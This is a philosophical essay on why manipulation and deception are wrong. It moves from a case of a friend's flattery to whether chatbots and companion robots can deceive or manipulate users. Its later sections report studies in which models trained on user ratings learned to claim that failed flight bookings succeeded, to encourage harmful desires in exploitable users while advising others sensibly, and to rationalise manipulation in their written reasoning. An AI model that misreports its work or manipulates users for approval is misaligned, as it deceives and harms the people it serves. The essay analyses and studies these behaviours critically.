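Suppose Marta tells her friend Leo at ten o'clock that she is going home, because she has to get up at six. Leo doesn't want to be alone yet. He tells her that nobody else makes him laugh the way she does, and that her last story was the best thing he has heard all month. He means every word, but he says it now because he knows she can rarely walk away from someone who is admiring her. She stays until eleven. Leo hasn't told her anything false, so if he has wronged her, it is probably not by deceiving her.

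The simplest explanation would be that Leo harms Marta. She loses an hour's sleep and might be tired and irritable at work. But if she enjoyed herself and felt fine the next day, Leo did her no harm, and on this explanation he did nothing wrong. Few philosophers, if any, think harm fully explains why manipulation is wrong, because manipulating people for their own good can seem wrong too. Harm can still make manipulation worse. If Leo does this every week, the lost sleep may be the most serious thing about it.

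Many people would say instead that Leo interfered with Marta's autonomy by getting round her decision to leave. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has relatively little to do with why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators usually leave the choice to their victims, and Leo's plan works only if Marta herself decides to stay. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by manipulating each other and perhaps couldn't cultivate otherwise. A man who waits a day before answering a message to avoid seeming too keen is trying to influence someone's feelings, but few people would want courtship without any of this.

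Defenders of autonomy can reply that pressure and false beliefs can make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, even if they still make their own choices. One of Marta's goals, for example, was to get enough sleep. Defenders can also reply that manipulation lovers would agree to may not be the wrongful kind.

A harder case for defenders of autonomy is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He was probably right to do so, but a non-manipulative way would have been better. If he protected her autonomy, it is unclear why. They could say that he undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run, which is plausible but won't satisfy anyone who thinks such trade-offs are themselves wrong.

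### Turning people's reasoning to other ends

In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) grants much of Buss's argument but still thinks manipulation makes a moral difference. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. She reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. In another version, an optical illusion leads her to the same mistake. Renzo is willing to accept that Bianca exercises her autonomy equally in both versions and is equally responsible for what she does.

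But in the first version Al has wronged Bianca and owes her protection from the consequences. Renzo thinks that if Clint could save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he ought to kill Al. The same reasoning applies when less is at stake. Someone who manipulates a person into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes her the extra cost, and someone who has estranged her from her family owes her help to reconcile with them.

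Al also deceives Bianca, so the example can't show what is wrong with manipulation on its own. But it does suggest that victims can have a complaint even if they reasoned as well as anyone could have. In 2025 Renzo explained the complaint by saying that manipulators use people's own practical reasoning to serve the manipulators' ends. He regards this as a special case of treating people merely as means, which Kant condemned. He thinks the complaint holds even when manipulators act for their victims' good, because they still impose an end on people who should be free to choose.

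Much then depends on why Marta stayed. A friend's loneliness is a reason to stay, and if Leo had mentioned his, she could have weighed it against getting up at six. By flattering her, he may have got her to do a kind thing for the wrong reason, because she enjoyed being praised. This would explain why she might feel slightly used afterwards, even though the evening was lovely. Still, "treating her merely as a means" sounds too severe for a few sincere compliments.

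Noggle gives a milder explanation, that manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, and mistakes are bad. If Marta still thought she ought to leave and stayed out of weakness, Leo led her into a small mistake. Cohen doubts that the badness of mistakes explains what is wrong with manipulation, and people do often feel that a manipulator has violated them, not just that they got something wrong.

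Neither explanation supports Cohen's ranking. Liars also lead people into mistakes and need their victims to reason from what they have heard, so deception usually shares the features that are supposed to make manipulation wrong.

### What friends can expect of each other

Patricia Greenspan argued in 2003 that wrongful manipulation is a kind of unfairness. Manipulators take more than their share of control over someone else's choice, and so set unfair terms for dealing with that person, much as companies do when they fix prices.

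Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of her examples is a colleague who always asks for a teacher's agreement on serious matters just before she starts a class, and looks agitated while asking. The teacher may have learned to see through this and still have a complaint, because the colleague's agitation distracts her from the decision. Another example is a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, on the grounds that he could have assigned a worse one. His employees may understand what he is doing, but they can't discuss it openly, which makes his terms hard to challenge.

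Greenspan thinks the complaint disappears if people have allowed for the influence. For example, friends may cheer each other up by steering the conversation towards happier things, and a teacher may show more enthusiasm for a subject than she feels. The complaint can also disappear if the terms between them were unfair to begin with, as when a subordinate can get an idea accepted only by letting the boss think of it as his own.

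Whether Leo wronged Marta would then depend on their friendship. If she would laugh to learn why he praised her, or often does the same to him, their friendship probably allows it. But if he does it every time she tries to leave, and she can't mention it without seeming cold, he is taking too much control over how their evenings end. The same compliments from a man selling her a timeshare would be objectionable even the first time.

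This seems the most realistic account of the case, but it needs a standard of fairness that isn't just based on what people are used to. In some families guilt trips are so common that everyone expects them, yet the people who give in to them may still have a fair complaint. Greenspan appeals to what people could *reasonably* expect, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what is reasonable.

Her approach also suggests that no single ranking of deception and manipulation holds everywhere. A bluff is fair in poker, but playing on an opponent's grief for his mother may not be. A little flattery between old friends is usually fairer than a lie.

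### Whether some other right explains the wrong

Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She thinks it is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She points to manipulation that doesn't seem to wrong anyone. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to goad him into trying something rash. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and owes him no apology.

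In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up normally needs a justification. Parmer also considers some of the examples from business and law too controversial to prove much, and thinks the conventions of competition can explain why players may trick one another.

Gibert has more trouble with cases where the wrong seems to be only manipulation. Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert is adding a right to fit the case, without a general theory of what rights people have. The objection has some force, but Molly's remark implies something false, and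 people who object to deception already accept something like a right not to be misled.

It doesn't help Marta, because Leo's compliments haven't misled her about anything she needed to know. Hiding her keys would have infringed an obvious right, but she has no right to leave a room without hearing praise, so on Gibert's view Leo seems to have done nothing wrong. Some people will find this sensible. But if Marta told Leo that he was always manipulating her into staying, Gibert would have to say that her complaint was mistaken or was really about something else. Parmer thinks people make such complaints too often for this to be plausible.

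Renzo criticised Gibert's view in another 2025 paper, and his own account of manipulation offers an alternative. If using people's reasoning in this way wrongs them, then manipulation is wrong even where no other right is at stake. Renzo's account makes better sense of Marta's complaint than Gibert's does, though she may also be exaggerating how badly Leo has treated her.

Gibert's view supports Cohen more than the other explanations do. If people have a right not to be misled but no right against manipulation as such, then in many cases deceiving them will wrong them but merely manipulating them will not.

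### The same hour, gained by a lie

Leo could also have kept Marta until eleven by telling her, falsely, that the ten o'clock bus wasn't running. Most people would probably think this worse than the compliments. She loses the same hour either way, but when he flattered her, she knew what time it was and what she was giving up. If he had lied about the bus, she wouldn't have known that she could leave. Cohen's ranking is right in this case.

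The answer changes if the manipulation is more severe. If Leo goes silent and looks wounded whenever Marta reaches for her coat, until she dreads visiting him, he is treating her worse than a friend who once lied to her about a bus. So the most we can claim is that deception is worse when the two acts are otherwise similar, and even that is uncertain. The lie may also be easier to deal with. Marta can check the timetable, and once she knows the bus is running, she can go home. But she may understand why Leo goes silent and still find it hard to leave.

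## Whether a machine without intentions can deceive or manipulate

Leo praised Marta because he wanted her to stay and knew that praise would keep her. A companion app might send its user the same compliments at the same hour, and she might stay up just as late, but it is unclear whether the app wants anything or knows anything about her. Most definitions of deception and manipulation require an intention. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, then under these definitions they can't deceive or manipulate anyone, even if their users are badly harmed.

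### Looking for an intention

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, doubts that philosophers will soon agree on whether chatbots have intentions. Even if they agreed that chatbots do, it would be hard to tell which intentions a particular system had. People can judge each other's motives fairly well because they have an innate ability to do so, can consult their own minds, and inherit thousands of years of experience with other people. None of this helps much with a language model. Tarsney thinks that researchers are getting better at finding out what a model "really believes", but that its desires and intentions look much harder to identify. Berger (2026), by contrast, wants to broaden the concepts of belief and intention so that they can apply to AI systems, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*.

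Sometimes a human supplies the missing intention. If a swindler gets a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the swindler is deceiving people and the chatbot is his tool. But when a model invents a slanderous story about a real person, probably nobody meant anyone to believe it. Tarsney also imagines a political campaign that uses a model to write a different text message to every voter. Some of the messages may be misleading without the staff knowing.

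The claim that manipulation requires intention faced difficulties even before chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that small children and people with certain personality disorders can behave manipulatively, though they may not have the complicated intentions that some theories require. Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get others to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. They needn't be aware of the aim. Her view makes it easier to count children as manipulators, but a program would still need an aim to qualify.

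The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests different content, layouts and notifications, and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or time spent on a site. Such an algorithm could easily produce a page that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it. It seems arbitrary to withhold the word just because a program chose it instead. But if manipulation needs no intention, it is hard to explain why harmless objects of many kinds don't manipulate people.

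### Influence that occurs because it works

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson take up this difficulty in *Manipulative machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Suppose a passer-by mistakes some mud for a crack in the pavement and steps around it. The mud has given him a false belief and changed what he does, but nobody would say it manipulated him. People can have this kind of effect too. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short post about the same work, describes a case in which another person sets off a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the other person hasn't manipulated him.

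Pepp and her colleagues suggest that a behaviour manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. Mud on a pavement doesn't manipulate people into stepping aside, because it would be there whether or not they did. But if an advertising algorithm shows people an advert when they are least able to resist, it does so partly because adverts shown at such moments have led to sales, even if nobody intended or noticed this.

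Whether the companion that answers "Goodnight" with "After all the time I give you, you're leaving already?" meets the condition depends on how its model came to produce the line. A language model might produce it only because it resembles dialogue in the novels and chat logs it was trained on. In that case the line isn't there because of its effect on users, so on this view it doesn't manipulate them, though it may upset them just as much. But if the developers trained the model on how long people stayed, and reproachful replies became more common because they kept people talking, the line meets the condition. Two apps could therefore send identical messages and only one of them be manipulative, and users couldn't tell which, because they can't see how either app came to write its message.

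The condition isn't sufficient for manipulation, since many good influences also occur because they work. A smoke alarm is shrill partly because shrill noises get people out of bed. A theory of manipulation still has to specify which kinds of influence are objectionable, which brings back the old disagreement over whether manipulation is trickery or pressure. But the condition can replace intention in one of its roles, separating manipulation from accidental influence.

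Pepp and her colleagues also consider two alternatives. One is that people might go on saying that machines manipulate them without meaning it literally, much as they say that a car refuses to start. The other is to ask what purpose the concept of manipulation serves and redefine it to serve that purpose better. Whether the source has a mind matters little if the purpose is to warn people about influences that bypass their judgment, but it matters a great deal if the purpose is to decide whom to blame. The word probably serves both purposes, which may be why people's reactions to these cases are so inconsistent.

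Sven Nyholm suggests something close to the first alternative. He reserves the term "manipulation" for beings with the right sort of agency and says that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influence. This cautious position may well be correct, but it leaves open whether manipulation-like influence is bad in the way manipulation is, which someone who has been up until two in the morning with a companion app will want to know.

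### Not caring about reasons

Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness looks better suited to machines, because it depends on the manipulator's lack of care about revealing reasons. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do so. Such a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. The manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an online marketing expert, starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

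A program that maximises time spent on an app meets the second condition almost automatically. If its score depends only on minutes, a reply that gives the user a good reason to stay scores the same as one that makes her feel guilty, provided both keep her there equally long. The first condition is harder to apply because it again raises the question of whether a program can aim at anything. A chess program aims to win in some thin sense, and that may be enough. Klenk leaves open whether such technologies are agents of manipulation or tools that people and firms use manipulatively.

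The account is also very broad. Klenk accepts that parents who get a toddler into a coat by whatever means are manipulating the child, but his definition is morally neutral, so it doesn't imply that they are doing wrong. A satnav that tells the driver to turn left without explaining why also seems to count as manipulating the driver, at least if its makers never considered whether to show the reason. Klenk might answer that the driver already has a good reason to follow it, but his definition is about whether the method *reveals* reasons, so it's not obvious that this helps.

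In a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk asks what it is to be manipulated. He argues that a person is manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour. Since injustices needn't involve anyone's intentions, technology can manipulate people on this view even if it is a mere tool. This at least separates what the machine is doing from what has happened to the user, which are easy to confuse. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), Klenk accepts that people who use AI as a tool are the most visible danger at present, but suggests that unintended manipulation may turn out to be a much greater one.

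### Fireflies and false bookings

Deception without intention is easier to accept, at least in animals. Krstić's main example is a predatory firefly. When a male of another species flashes overhead, the female answers with the signal that females of his species use. He comes down to mate and she eats him. She presumably does not know that she is misleading anyone, and she flashes because food tends to arrive when she does.

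Krstić defines deception by function. A behaviour's function is, roughly, the past effect that explains why the behaviour has spread or lasted while others died out. The firefly's signal has lasted because it brings food by misleading males, so misleading them is its function. Some monkeys deceive others by giving a leopard alarm when a rival male approaches, which sends everyone up the trees and keeps the rival out of the group. A monkey who gives the same alarm because he has mistaken a bush for a leopard also misleads the others, but only by accident, so he hasn't deceived them.

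Humans, like the firefly, can deceive without intending to. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to widen their pupils because it made them look beautiful. It may have worked because wide pupils are a sign of sexual arousal, which the women couldn't have known. If so, Krstić would say that they were *deceptive* but not *deceitful*, since he keeps "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead.

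Krstić was writing about people and animals, but his idea also applies to trained programs. Functions in his sense don't require breeding, since a connection in the brain can acquire one by outlasting its neighbours as the brain learns. Training a model similarly strengthens some patterns at the expense of others. Suppose a chatbot tells customers it has booked their flight when it hasn't, and this habit grew during training because customers who believed it gave good ratings. The function of the message is then to mislead them, and the chatbot is deceptive whether or not it has a mind.

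On the same view, many of a chatbot's falsehoods aren't deception. A model that invents a legal case may be more like the monkey with the bush. *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes systems that use falsehood as a strategy, which it regards as the clearest kind of deception, from systems that merely copy common mistakes from their training data. It treats sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a more complicated case. Krstić's analysis helps to explain why. Flattery might win approval because users believe it, in which case it works by misleading them, or because they enjoy it without believing it.

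Some researchers prefer to define deception by its benefit to the deceiver. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on theories of animal signalling and describes AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. But it is hard to say what benefits a chatbot. Krstić's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require the deceiver to gain anything.

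### A standard based on what users would endorse

Krstić's analysis requires some knowledge of how a behaviour came about, which outsiders often don't have. Tarsney avoids the problem by looking only at how AI-generated statements affect the people who read them. He also thinks the rules people apply to each other are too lenient for machines. People tolerate a lawyer who professes total confidence in her client because they expect it and allow for it, and because nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that misleading others in this way does much damage. An AI system might do a great deal of damage by sending well-chosen truths to millions of people and adapting them to each person.

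His standard compares people's actual beliefs and choices with those they would endorse under what he calls semi-ideal conditions, in which they have been given all the publicly available information relevant to a question and have had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices.

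For example, a woman might think there is a 50% chance that a herbal tea will help her sleep, but would say 60% if she had read all the evidence at leisure. A message that lowers her estimate to 40% is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 90%, because it leaves her 30 points away from 60% instead of 10. Tarsney offers a simpler test for choices. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that her better-informed self would consider worse than what she would otherwise have chosen.

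Tarsney's test deliberately depends on what the woman herself would endorse, not on what is true or good for her. Otherwise a system could pass the test while hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney doesn't want AI developers deciding when hiding evidence would help people.

Cohen separates deception from manipulation by how an influence works, while Tarsney separates them only by whether it changes beliefs or choices, and one statement often changes both. On Tarsney's account, Leo's lie deceives Marta about the bus and, if she would rather have gone home, also manipulates her into staying. The account also leaves no separate category for misleading manipulation. Cohen calls the shop that advertises a discount for cash a case of manipulation without deception, but for Tarsney it is deceptive, because customers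 with both shops' prices in front of them and time to compare wouldn't think it was cheaper.

By this standard, Ana's guilt trip isn't manipulative if her brother would agree on reflection that he ought to drive her to the airport, however hard she pressured him. Tarsney says openly that he is interested in outcomes, while others look at the process. The standard also counts a chatbot as deceptive if it repeats a common error about vitamins, though most people wouldn't judge a neighbour so harshly. Neither result is a serious objection if the standard is only a rule for machines, but they would make it hard to accept as an account of what "deception" and "manipulation" mean.

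The main difficulty is practical, because testing a system directly would require researchers to find out what people believed before and after reading its output, and what they would believe with full information and time. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, so he proposes that other AI systems do most of the checking and add missing context to misleading statements.

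Researchers can study manipulation by a language model without deciding whether the model intended it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both process and outcome, recording how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts manipulative replies by what the output does, and one category covers patterns that steer users towards longer or repeated conversations.

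### What training on approval produces

Pepp's and Krstić's accounts both depend on the factual claim that training can make misleading or manipulative behaviour more common because such behaviour works. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this claim on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

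Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed in a way they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model stopped mentioning it and often reported that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

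In the most worrying result, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and only 2% of them were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging a harmful desire. The model identified these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might well miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed little or no change.

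Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety examples, but this didn't help much, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model began steering users away from booking instead, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is closer to manipulation than to lying, though the question arguably still deceives, since it implies that the flight is available.

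The researchers built settings in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings, and they used simulated users, but nobody designed the particular lie or the remark about the weather. The conversations had at most two exchanges, so they can't show what months of training on a companion's long conversations would do. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

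Williams and colleagues also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user to that end. These statements don't settle whether the model has intentions, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually arrives at its answers. Williams and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion.

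Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one experiment. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences. Models that learned to sell 6.3% more also produced 14% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more. The last figure is a relative increase and may start from a low level. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can either increase or reduce the harmful behaviour models pick up from reinforcement learning, in which rewarded outputs become more likely. The direction depends on how researchers set up the task.

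So it is reasonable to believe that training on approval or engagement can produce behaviour that meets Pepp's condition or Krstić's. Whether it has done so in a particular companion app depends on how the maker trained the app.

### When the company is the deceiver

Often the company's intentions are clear enough that there is no need to ask about the machine's mind. If a company instructs its companion to tell users "I'm a real person, you know", and they believe it, the company has deceived them through the program, as it could have through a forged letter.

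The case is less clear if the company only told its engineers to increase the time people spend on the app, and they trained the model on that figure. The model now reproaches users for saying goodnight, though nobody wrote or thought of these reproaches. One chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's volume, by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, argues that this kind of manipulation is emergent, resembles collective action, and cannot be traced to any one person's intentions. Users also contribute to it when they reward a reply they might have been better off without.

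That may be true of individuals, but the company still chose what to train for. It wanted people to stay and didn't ask whether its methods would give them any reason to stay. This is almost exactly what Klenk means by manipulation, and it fits Baron's description of an aim pursued recklessly. Both descriptions are also easier to believe of a company than of a program, since companies have aims in a fairly ordinary sense. The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the result is weaker now that Williams and colleagues have published their findings. Whether the company is legally liable is a separate question.

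Deception is harder to attribute to a careless company. Suppose an airline trains its booking assistant on customer ratings, and the assistant starts to report bookings that don't exist. On the traditional definition, the airline hasn't deceived anyone, because it never intended customers to believe in those bookings. It has been negligent, and on Krstić's analysis the assistant's messages are deceptive, but no one has been deceitful. If the airline then reads customers' complaints, sees that satisfaction scores are still excellent, and leaves the assistant as it is, it is knowingly letting customers go on believing something false. It is then much harder to deny that the airline is deceiving them.

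## Whether a companion's appearance and talk of feelings deceive its users

A customer whose flight booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport, but someone who wrongly believes that a companion is fond of them may never find out. It is also harder to say whether anyone has deceived them. Philosophers were debating this question about robots long before most people had talked to a chatbot. In *In the hands of machines*, Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argued that robots for older people aren't capable of real friendship, love or concern, and that people can feel cared for by a robot only if they are deluded about what it offers.

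Sparrow and Sparrow think this delusion is bad even when it makes people happy. They hold that people have a duty to see the world as it is, so thinking of an expensive toy as a friend is a minor moral failure. More importantly, most people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. That is why most would refuse to swap their lives for a simulator that gave them convincing experiences of better ones. Anyone who sets out to create the illusion therefore harms the person who falls for it, whatever the motive.

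This is a strong objection to giving people false beliefs, but companions may not need them to work. In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow allow that someone might enjoy a robot without any delusion. They compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. The comparison may have been fair in 2006, when they suspected that most robot pets soon ended up at the back of a cupboard, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that someone has talked to every night for three years.

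Other philosophers replied that companion robots don't deceive anyone. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued that Paro's makers never intended anyone to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, answer that deception doesn't require intention, and that people can have false beliefs about Paro without taking it for an animal. Someone may know it is a machine and still think it enjoys being stroked. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the viceroy butterfly, which birds avoid because it looks like an inedible species, and men who believe their motionless sex dolls love them.

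The dolls show a difficulty with this view. If a false belief is enough for deception, a teddy bear deceives any child who thinks it is lonely. Krstić's definition by function avoids this result. A companion's sighs might persist as a feature because users who believe in them keep talking, but nothing similar explains why a doll lies still. Sharkey and Sharkey, however, are mainly concerned with harm. They think robot deception is wrong when it has bad effects, such as leading people to confide in a machine without realising who else may hear. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also focuses on the effects on the recipient. Sharkey and Sharkey could make their argument about harm without calling every false belief like the child's a deception.

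### The magician and the audience

In 1993 Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple, suggested that designers could learn from magicians, who play supernatural characters on stage but don't claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. By the same standard, a company could build a warm and attentive companion, provided that its users knew the warmth belonged to a character.

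Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, argues that users help to create a robot's performance, and that philosophers could describe what happens without using the word "deception". People who chase Pokémon through the streets with their phones experience a single game rather than a real street and an illusory creature. Similarly, when a robot's display of emotion succeeds, its user experiences emotion and not the appearance of it. If someone later objects that the emotion wasn't real, the performance has failed.

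This probably describes well how companion chat feels to users. But Coeckelbergh also says that such a failure needn't matter if everyone knew it was a show, but does matter if someone had claimed that the machine has emotions. This seems to be the ordinary distinction between pretending and deceiving, so he seems to gain little by dropping the word "deception".

Companions also differ from magic shows in ways that make the distinction harder to keep. An audience knows when a magic show is over, but a companion doesn't mark where its performance ends. It may play a devoted girlfriend and then, in the same voice, give instructions for descaling a kettle that the user is supposed to believe. Sharkey and Sharkey add that some audiences, such as young children and people with dementia, may not know that they are watching a trick.

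### What a robot can mislead people about

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks the debate has run together several kinds of deception. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks people's normal expectations of such signals, and this serves some further purpose. The purpose may be the robot's or that of someone behind it, so the robot needn't have a mind. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the signal is about:

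- External state deception is about the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it appears to be sad but feels nothing.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away but goes on filming.

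Danaher thinks people can judge external state deception by the rules they already apply to each other. More surprisingly, he claims that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. He bases this claim on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which concerns what people are entitled to believe about a robot when deciding how to treat it.

Danaher starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's feelings. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only go by what he does. He then argues that no other evidence should override behaviour. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody thinks that their affection is fake. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to believe that it does. He treats behaviour as the best evidence of caring, not as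 all there is to it.

People can still be wrong on this view if they judge too quickly. Painted eyes, for example, don't show that a robot can see. Danaher would check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe what they are wearing. He asks whether the behaviour is complete and consistent. A robot that professes affection but works against its user's interests is a false friend because its behaviour is inconsistent. In his view, a robot that shows only a few signs of affection has limited rather than fake affection.

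### Whether behaviour is enough

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, objects that people look for the best explanation of a creature's behaviour rather than simply matching it to another's. Since the best explanation depends on more than the behaviour itself, Smids thinks people should also consider how designers made the robot, what those designers intended, and how its construction compares with human biology.

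This objection is even stronger for chatbots than for robots. When Leo tells Marta that he will miss her, the best explanation may well be that he will. But developers train language models on human writing, in which people often say this to each other, so a model would probably learn to produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything. The model's words are therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from Leo, though this doesn't prove that it feels nothing.

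Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that behaviour alone can't settle such questions even between people. In his example, a woman decides that her boyfriend is only pretending to love her because he won't marry her, although every other sign, including brain scans and lie detectors, suggests that his love is real. They part, and he behaves in the same way towards another woman, who has no doubt that he loves her. One of the women may be wrong, but they don't disagree about what he did, so something other than his behaviour must explain their different conclusions.

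According to Musiał, Danaher now accepts that people may reason from behaviour to its best explanation, and that what goes on inside a robot matters. He still thinks behaviour is sufficient evidence of it. But he had earlier counted observable brain activity as behaviour. If activity inside a computer also counts, researchers who examine the workings of a language model are studying its behaviour too, and the theory is much less superficial than it sounds.

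Danaher also argues that when people are unsure whether they owe duties to a being, they should err on the side of assuming they do. Even if this caution justifies treating a companion kindly, it doesn't justify the companion's claims about itself, such as that it loves its user. Similarly, a driver who sees a shape in the road at night should brake in case it is a child, but he shouldn't tell his passengers that he saw one.

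### Friends who are also spies

Danaher is much more worried about robots that hide things. People expect a robot that looks away to have stopped watching, so he thinks it may have betrayed them if it keeps filming. He borrows his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as buying and selling, with thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty, and betrayal gives people good reason to reconsider what such a relation meant. Danaher argues that companies that sell robots as friends can't escape the duties of friendship by pointing out that their products are robots.

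Danaher thinks this explanation works only for people who accept a robot's affection as genuine. If the relationship was fake from the start, he says, it is hard to explain why a companion's spying is worse than a website's. But a fraudster who courts a widow for her savings does something worse than picking her pocket, even though he never loved her, because she trusted him as a lover. Faked affection can likewise create the trust that makes a companion's spying so hurtful. People can therefore take hidden state deception as seriously as Danaher does without agreeing that superficial state deception is harmless.

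A chatbot company may hide the purpose of the feelings its bot expresses. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who knows that his girlfriend is a bot, but whose bot expresses emotions designed to sell him a premium subscription or extract sensitive data. She calls this undoubtedly deceptive. It is deceptive if he believes that the endearments have no such purpose, but many people assume that apps are designed to make money. If he recognizes the sales technique and pays anyway, the company may have manipulated him without deceiving him.

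### Knowing it is a machine and feeling liked

Kaczmarek's main case involves no hidden sales technique. After several days of conversation with an AI girlfriend, a man is under no illusion that she is human, but he lets her simulated adoration charm him, and he feels less lonely and more attractive. One respondent to the Elon survey described a similar feeling.

The man may be pretending, as readers of novels do when they cry over characters they know never existed. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that human-like signals can set off emotional reactions directly, without any false belief. If that happens here, the man feels liked without believing that anyone likes him, and on the traditional definition nobody has deceived him about the bot's feelings.

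Or he may be deceiving himself. He wants to be adored, and the wish affects his judgment until he half believes that the bot adores him. If the bot feels nothing, that belief is false. Kaczmarek thinks this self-deception goes against a duty to try not to be wrong about oneself and the world, though other values can outweigh that duty. She also thinks that the man might reasonably reproach himself for settling for a simulation, while other people may have no right to. His part in the mistake doesn't excuse the company if it wrote the endearments expecting lonely people to believe them, much as a victim's eagerness to hear about easy money doesn't excuse a swindler.

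A user might also form a false belief about himself. If he concludes that he is irresistible to women because the bot says it adores him, he may be wrong even though he has always known it is a bot. The usual warning that he is talking to a machine would not necessarily correct that belief.

The media scholar Simone Natale calls more ordinary illusions "banal deception". As *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) explains, he places them towards the opposite end of a spectrum from attempts at fraud. His examples include the humanlike, gendered voices of Alexa and Siri. People know that Alexa isn't a woman but accept the voice because it makes the device easier to use. On the traditional definition, this isn't deception about what Alexa is, because nobody ends up with a false belief about it.

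Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply Natale's idea to chatbots. They focus on features such as typing dots, sympathetic phrases and general friendliness, which are part of the product's normal design rather than separate tricks. They think the effects build up over many conversations, and that auditors should therefore follow conversations over time instead of looking at single screenshots. They also take up Natale's suggestion that users "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception". They admit that calling users complicit may seem harsh, but hope that users who recognise their own part will find it easier to stop.

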